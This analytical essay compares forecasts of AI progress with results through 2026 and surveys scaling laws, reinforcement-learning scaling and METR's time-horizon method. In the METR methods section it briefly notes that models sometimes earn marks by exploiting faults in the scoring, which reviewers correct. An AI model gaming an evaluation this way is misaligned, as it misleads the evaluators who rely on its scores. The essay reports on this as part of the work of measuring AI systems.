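FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Todd forecast that the best AI score would be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. By his account, the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* supports the first figure, giving 40.7%. The 94% figure needs some caution because, as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records, Epoch corrected the problem set in June 2026 after finding errors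 in 42% of the problems. Todd and the other panelists had made their forecasts for the uncorrected set, on which 94% would have been harder to reach.

The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on competitive programming problems, proved too low sooner. Todd expected a best score of 23% at the end of 2026, again well above the average panelist's forecast, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

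His account of the time horizon is a little too harsh on the panel. He writes that most people expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. The institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, and dates METR's measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes to 8 May. That measurement exceeded only the public's median, though AI still had more than seven months to pass the other two. Panelists were also still answering when METR published it, so some may have known the result.

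The panel's longer forecast for the same measure looks more questionable. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, about 2.4 doublings short of eight. If the experts meant the middle of 2030, 50 months after the survey opened, they expected a doubling about every 21 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 for its 50% horizon, and less since 2024. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have misjudged the exponential trend, which many people find hard to extend by eye.

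Todd thinks he made a similar mistake by extrapolating benchmark scores linearly. If a score that has risen from 2% to 4% is doubling, the next three values are 8%, 16% and 32%, rather than the 6%, 8% and 10% that adding two points each time would give. The growth has to level off near 100%. He also expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow partway back to the older trend, but it did not.

But "almost everyone" is too strong. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Most had found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030. At the end of the year, Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The table combines this comparison with the later forecasts by Todd and the panel.

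| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 60% | 72.6% |
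| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Median expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

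The newsletter readers predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly, while Todd later gave a lower number for a date a year after theirs. The readers were self-selected enthusiasts, and enthusiasts will look skilful in a year of fast progress. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

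Their largest error was on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If they had applied the threefold growth that the more optimistic of them expected to that figure, they would have predicted $19.2 billion, still far below $30.4 billion. The panel's superforecasters later also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's account, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. His own forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by December, may turn out too high.

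An older analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, by a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also found that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress. But they overestimated growth in computing and, to a lesser extent, the economic indicators. Forecasters therefore seem to have been underestimating benchmark progress since before the current boom, while their economic forecasts have gone from too high to too low.

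### The mathematics surprise

Forecasts and claims differ most on famous open problems in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The expert panel was less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or lower, and another quarter at 81% or higher.

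In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In October it released a large collection of other results. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #189* that these include solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, found with an average of three hours of computation per question.

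If the Navier–Stokes proof is right, an event that the median researcher placed about 30 years away happened in less than two. Nobody has verified the proof yet, and verifying it could take several years. The prize rules require publication and then a two-year wait for mathematicians to accept the proof. OpenAI has also warned that any of its October results not checked by computer could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). But the 2054 forecast would still look bad if the Navier–Stokes proof failed and a fair number of the other results on long-standing problems held up.

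Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed that solving hard problems with known answers was much easier than producing new ideas. But in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how companies could automate AI research and have vastly superhuman systems by the end of 2027. Todd cites the group's own later assessment that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

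At 70–90% of the scenario's pace, something it placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would arrive three to ten months late, between July 2027 (24 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 27 months after publication) and February 2028 (24 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 34 months). This calculation assumes that one rate applies throughout, but the scenario accelerates sharply once AI systems do most of the research. Events up to 2026 cannot confirm that feedback loop, because it was supposed to take off later.

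The grade for *AI 2027* also depends on the measurements used. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario implies. At an 80% success rate, the length of task at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the scenario, so the gap was widening. The scenario seems to be running slightly late judged by revenue and benchmark scores, but Naam's workplace data suggest that it is wrong about AI's ability to handle long tasks, which drives its plot.

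### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

In the AI Digest survey, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate overall. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. The survey's benchmark results therefore give little reason to trust one group's AGI dates over the other's.

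People who expect AGI at very different times can agree about next year's AI benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades. They differ mainly on how much a high score indicates about progress towards AGI. The benchmark RE-Bench, for example, consists of well-defined research problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

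Even a good benchmark forecast can be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose somebody thinks an early and a late arrival equally likely, and the score that AI systems went on to achieve had a 60% chance under the early view and a 50% chance under the late one. That result moves the odds to 60 to 50 in favour of an early arrival, a probability of about 55%. Five such results would raise it to 71% if they were independent, but they are not, because much the same models, trained on the same generation of chips, produced all five scores.

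Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, meaning whether events that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Many forecasts of the next year's benchmark results can now be checked, but the only AGI forecasts settled so far are those whose dates passed without AGI. These forecasts were all too early, which would be true however far away AGI was, so they can't be used to estimate when it will arrive.

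The panel's misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are still some evidence against its late dates, but how much depends on each panelist's reasons. A panelist who chose 2050 because they expected mathematics to remain hard for AI into the 2030s has lost much of the support for that date and should probably move it earlier. One who expected high scores, but doubted that AI with such scores could do most jobs, has much less reason to change.

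## Experiments on scaling

Forecasters disagree about AGI partly because they expect different things from larger models, and scaling experiments are the most direct evidence on this. A research team trains many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, records how well each one predicts new text, and fits a curve to the results. The team can then extend the curve to estimate how well a model too expensive to train more than once will predict text.

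The curve describes the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have an average loss of 0.69, and at 100% its loss would be zero.

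### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, at sizes from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss, a measure of prediction error, followed a power law, falling as the number of parameters grew. Each doubling reduced it by about 5%, as long as neither data nor computation was the limit. The network's shape had little effect, even when its ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40.

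When Kaplan and colleagues spent a given amount of computation C as efficiently as possible, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05). Halving the loss would therefore take 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times as much computation, or about a million times as much. They saw no sign of the trend flattening at the upper end, though they acknowledged that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" advised developers to use extra computation mostly to make models larger. With ten times the computation, it recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies then built models with hundreds of billions of parameters and trained them on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

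Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, contradicting Kaplan and colleagues' advice to grow size faster. They traced the error partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled training. Training makes large adjustments to a model at first and small ones near the end, and the small ones bring the loss down. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. That loss was too high because the small adjustments had not happened yet, so short training looked worse than it is. At low computing budgets, this made small models with long training seem best, which exaggerated how fast the ideal size grows with the budget. Most of the earlier models were also much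 smaller than the ones Hoffmann and colleagues used.

To test their conclusion, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. A group of forecasters had predicted that the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, would be 63.4%.

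Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7

E is the floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

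1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer who uses ten times as much computation and increases N and D by the same factor multiplies each by √10, or about 3.2.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
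| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's computation | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |

Most of Gopher's reducible error came from a shortage of data, which is why a smaller model could beat it. The tenfold increase over Chinchilla lowers the total loss by less than 4%, but it lowers the part above the floor by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175. A hundredfold increase would halve that part. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a much larger figure, a millionfold, mainly because it has no floor and so describes halving the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove.

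The formula contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that the published exponents were rounded too heavily. The claimed precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The faulty formula also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, so the practical advice did not change.

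With the corrected numbers, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, and ten times the computation lowers it to 1.92. The reducible part of the loss falls by 34% instead of 29%. But the corrected floor is 1.82, which is 0.13 higher than the original, while ten times the computation lowers the loss by only 0.05 to 0.07. Even in this well-studied case, the uncertainty about how much further the loss can fall is larger than the gain from ten times the computation.

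### Prediction error and useful ability

People buy language models for what they can do, but no formula predicts from a loss of 1.86 whether a model can draft a contract or run a laboratory. Researchers also disagree about how smoothly such abilities improve.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size, beyond which scores rose sharply. They called these abilities "emergent". Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time, independently, scores 0.7¹⁰, or 3%. At 80% it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then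 rises steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps in some cases.

Du and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). At many points during training, they measured the Brier score and the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Both measures are continuous, yet they began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that the results of small models learning addition formed two separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. If larger models are just more likely to land in the successful cluster, a company that trains one model at each size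 would see a sudden jump even though the odds of success had changed gradually.

On the other side, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes a study of several thousand models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve common benchmarks. An average over many questions could still hide jumps in particular skills. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to have explained many of the famous examples, but not all of them.

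The outcome of this dispute matters less for AGI forecasts than it might seem. Even if an ability improves smoothly on the right measure, forecasters still have to find that measure before the ability appears, and then work out what score a job requires. A developer can use a scaling law to predict the next model's loss quite well without knowing what that model will be able to do.

### The case for scaling

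The best-known argument for relying on computation is Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. General methods then overtook those programs as computation became cheaper. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning, and concluded that researchers should develop methods that keep improving with more computation instead of trying to supply the answers themselves. IBM's speech group and Deep Blue both fit his account.

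Sutton's argument favours a class of methods, but it does not show that predicting text with transformers is the one that leads to AGI. Blind search can also use any amount of computation, and it failed because of the combinatorial explosion. The scaling laws add a measurement missing from Sutton's essay, showing that one particular method kept improving at a steady rate over many orders of magnitude. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports that Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet, credit the discovery of these laws with leading them to the present approach. Before then, most researchers had looked for progress in better network designs.

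Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a recent case for scaling in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that the many techniques used to develop AI mostly draw out abilities that come from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI's models gained new abilities as they got better at prediction. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. The latest models made advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which level of loss, so Pachocki expects further reductions in loss to bring abilities that nobody is testing for yet.

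He also responds to the concern that computation will become too expensive. Better training algorithms lower the loss without more computation, and AI systems may soon help to find them. He thinks an "avalanche" of such discoveries, like the one he saw in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. This is a conjecture about research that scaling experiments don't test. The comparison with mathematics may be too optimistic, because training experiments take time and computing power, while a mathematical proof mostly needs thought.

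### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Amodei as saying that developers mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023. In 2024, reinforcement learning became a new focus. Developers now use it to improve a model's chains of reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks with tests.

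Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large systematic study of how this training scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.) They tested models on mathematics problems held back from training and found that the share solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

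Here R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In this example, A is 0.61, the ceiling they found for their best method, and the other values are invented: R₀ = 0.25, C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. The model then solves 43% of the problems after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 8,000 and 57% after 16,000, and it never passes 61% however long it trains.

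A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one long run correctly predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depends on the method, and doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The size of the starting model also matters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that, in the same experiments, a larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning to overtake a smaller one. So pretraining and reinforcement learning are partly complementary, and a poor base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

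Whether a ceiling matters in practice is less clear. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both fit the existing data almost perfectly. They differ only at larger amounts of computation, where the S-shaped curve levels off and the simpler one keeps rising, and most researchers can't afford to train with that much. Extrapolation worked well up to about twice the computation in mathematics, but less well for coding and planning. That range is much smaller than the six orders of magnitude in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

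Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that the gains are real but argues that they are very expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's own benchmark data to compare reinforcement learning with inference compute. A developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Such increases were affordable at first because developers started with very little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. From there, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training by about a third. The next tenfold increase more than triples the cost, and the one after that multiplies it by eight.

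Part of the reason is that the model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In pretraining it receives a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single grade, right or wrong. Ord estimates that the model can learn between 1,000 and a million times less information per hour of training than in pretraining.

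He concludes that most future gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model. How much that matters depends on how often people use it. If the reinforcement learning costs $1 million and an answer costs one cent, scaling up the training 10,000 times brings its one-time cost to $10 billion. Scaling up the reasoning 100 times raises the cost of an answer to $1, so the extra spending reaches $10 billion after about 10 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number quickly, but a laboratory working on a few hundred hard research problems never would.

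Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly, so the burden may not last. Epoch AI also considers the data on reinforcement learning thin and thinks developers have probably made this training much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues' precision fix, for example, raised the performance ceiling without a larger training budget. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra reasoning is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve, but more reinforcement learning can help with tasks a model can't solve however long it reasons. Ord's ratio is therefore reasonable evidence about the early reasoning models but weak evidence about those of late 2026.

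Developers also run models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor over many steps. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. If the chance falls to 0.1%, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. So even with diminishing returns on each step, the length of task an agent can finish can grow quickly. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, and one misunderstanding can spoil every later step. There are also fewer controlled scaling experiments on agents than on mathematics problems.

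### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI published Pachocki's post on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The post contains the first public record of how well OpenAI's base models (the models after pretraining) have predicted text since GPT-3.5. It measures this by log-perplexity, or loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open mathematics problems about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI measured this on a sample of its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94.

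The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and began to fall steeply only with GPT-5.3. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining. If so, the models became much more capable while their perplexity barely changed, which makes it a poor measure of their intelligence during those years. Pachocki partly concedes this, listing among the metric's weaknesses that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity.

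The flat stretch might also be partly an illusion. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, a later model with a loss of 0.90 per token would be as good as an older one with 0.82, but the chart would not show that improvement. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it, though he notes that the sample of test data is small.

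The fall in loss in 2026 is good evidence that pretraining still improves, but it doesn't prove that pretraining still scales, because the chart plots loss against time and gives no figures for computation. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from computing, which a scaling law would need to separate.

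The link between lower loss and mathematical results is also weaker than the post suggests. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results began to appear once OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. thezvi accepts that account but notes that everything about these models improves over time, so the lower loss may not have caused the results. Each solution in OpenAI's October collection also took hours of computation, and a good base model limited to a few seconds of computation might have found far fewer of them.

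Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He says that nobody knows the floor for this data, and that as models approach it, smaller reductions will bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, since the errors that remain near the floor are probably the hardest to eliminate. But his claim also means that a slower fall in perplexity would not be evidence against it unless somebody could measure the floor, and the two fits to Chinchilla's data show how hard that is.

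Outsiders can check very little of this so far. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies whose models use different tokens would have to agree on another unit, such as loss per character, before they could compare results.

### Whether this is still scaling

Current frontier models are still transformers, and developers still train them by backpropagation, starting with pretraining. If those features define the method, everything since 2020 can count as scaling. Under a narrower definition, in which the method is learning to predict text, scaling took developers most of the way to GPT-4, and they then had to add other techniques. Amodei uses the broader definition and describes reinforcement learning as a new type of scaling added to the training process.

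Scaling is best defined as using more of an existing ingredient rather than adding a new one. By that definition, OpenAI was scaling when it used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor o1. Training a text predictor to reason by grading its answers was a change of method, even though reinforcement learning is decades old and Sutton would recognise it as the kind of general method he recommended.

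People on both sides tend to define scaling in the way that favours them. If one researcher had predicted in 2022 that larger language models would solve open problems in mathematics, and another that they never would without a new idea, both could now claim to have been right. The first could point to a transformer with far more computation, and the second to reinforcement learning and long reasoning as the new idea. The researchers who told the AAAI in 2025 that scaling "current approaches" was unlikely to yield AGI could defend their prediction in the same way, by choosing what counts as a current approach, and so could those who disagreed with them.

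If current methods are enough to reach AGI, a forecaster can extend their scaling curves, estimate future budgets and derive a date. If progress depends on adding a new method whenever an old one becomes too expensive, the curves only predict progress between additions. Developers have made perhaps two large additions since 2020, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and long reasoning at inference, and they arrived together. That is too few to estimate when the next will come. A testable prediction about scaling would have to list its methods in advance, for example a transformer with pretraining, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and longer reasoning, and count any system that needed something else as a miss.

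## Measured capabilities since 2023

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, so finding out what the model can do requires testing it. Researchers usually do this with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. A score of 60% means little to someone who has not seen the tasks. METR's time horizon has become the best-known measure partly because it expresses a task's difficulty as the time a person needs to complete it.

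### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

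The model then attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on how much text it can produce. Reviewers look for runs in which it earned the marks by exploiting a fault in the scoring, and correct them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the task's length in human time, the model's chance of success is

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with h = 60 minutes and b = 1. Its chance is 80% on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

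### From minutes to days

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some leading models. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January 2026 release of the current suite.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
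| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's range |

METR (2026) corrected a mistake in March 2026 in the regularisation term that keeps its fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, so the January values for the newest models are somewhat too high. This error is small compared with the more than 250-fold rise in horizons over three years.

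The horizon's estimated doubling time, and any forecast that extends the trend, depends heavily on the starting date. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) measured doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year.

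The results also depend on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The larger suite lowered the estimated time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by 35% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which probably makes the doubling time since 2024 look too short. This can't explain all of the acceleration, because the horizon also grew quickly above that range, from one hour to 5.3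 hours between February and November 2025, doubling about every 113 days.

### How good the human times are

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. One of his complaints is that METR timed a very small, unrepresentative group of people.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried to estimate how much errors in the human task times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the growth rate from one model to the next unchanged.

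An error that grows with task length would not cancel out in this way. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would have underestimated the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. So Witkin's complaint is a good reason to distrust a claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that horizons are growing exponentially on tasks of this kind.

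### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 the leading models were succeeding at nearly everything in the suite, so the success rate could fall to 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The human times for the other 26 are estimates. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that for these reasons she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. She still concluded from it that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too conservative.

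METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier ones. An increase from 16 hours in March to 40 in September is 1.3 doublings, or one about every four and a half months. The pace would be slightly slower if Mythos was really above 16 hours.

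Models did worse on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the results clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A check on the 80% horizon

Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If it succeeds half the time at 16 hours, its 80% horizon should be

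16 × (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) = 16 × 0.322 ≈ 5.2 hours

METR's value for Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Naam gives about four hours, which is closer to the prediction but still below it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation predicts 3.9 hours, but METR's value was 1 hour and 10 minutes.

The models therefore fail more often on fairly short tasks than a steady risk of mistakes would imply, probably because some tasks are too hard for a model whatever their length. If one task in ten is too hard, and the hourly risk of a mistake is constant on the rest, the predicted 80% horizon for Mythos Preview drops to 3.2 hours, close to the measured one. METR has direct evidence of such differences between tasks. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

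Since 16 hours is a lower bound, the real shortfall may be larger. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours, a steady risk of failure would imply an 80% horizon of 7.7 hours. However, METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so a few badly estimated long tasks could distort the comparison. The 80% value is more reliable because METR has many more tasks near that length.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

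Any single benchmark is useful for only a few years, between the time when every model fails it and the time when every model passes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, so that Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same tests. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

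expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2, a model at 140 on the index would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 88%, and one at 170 would score 98%. The first two ten-point steps on the index each add 38 percentage points to the score, but the last adds only ten.

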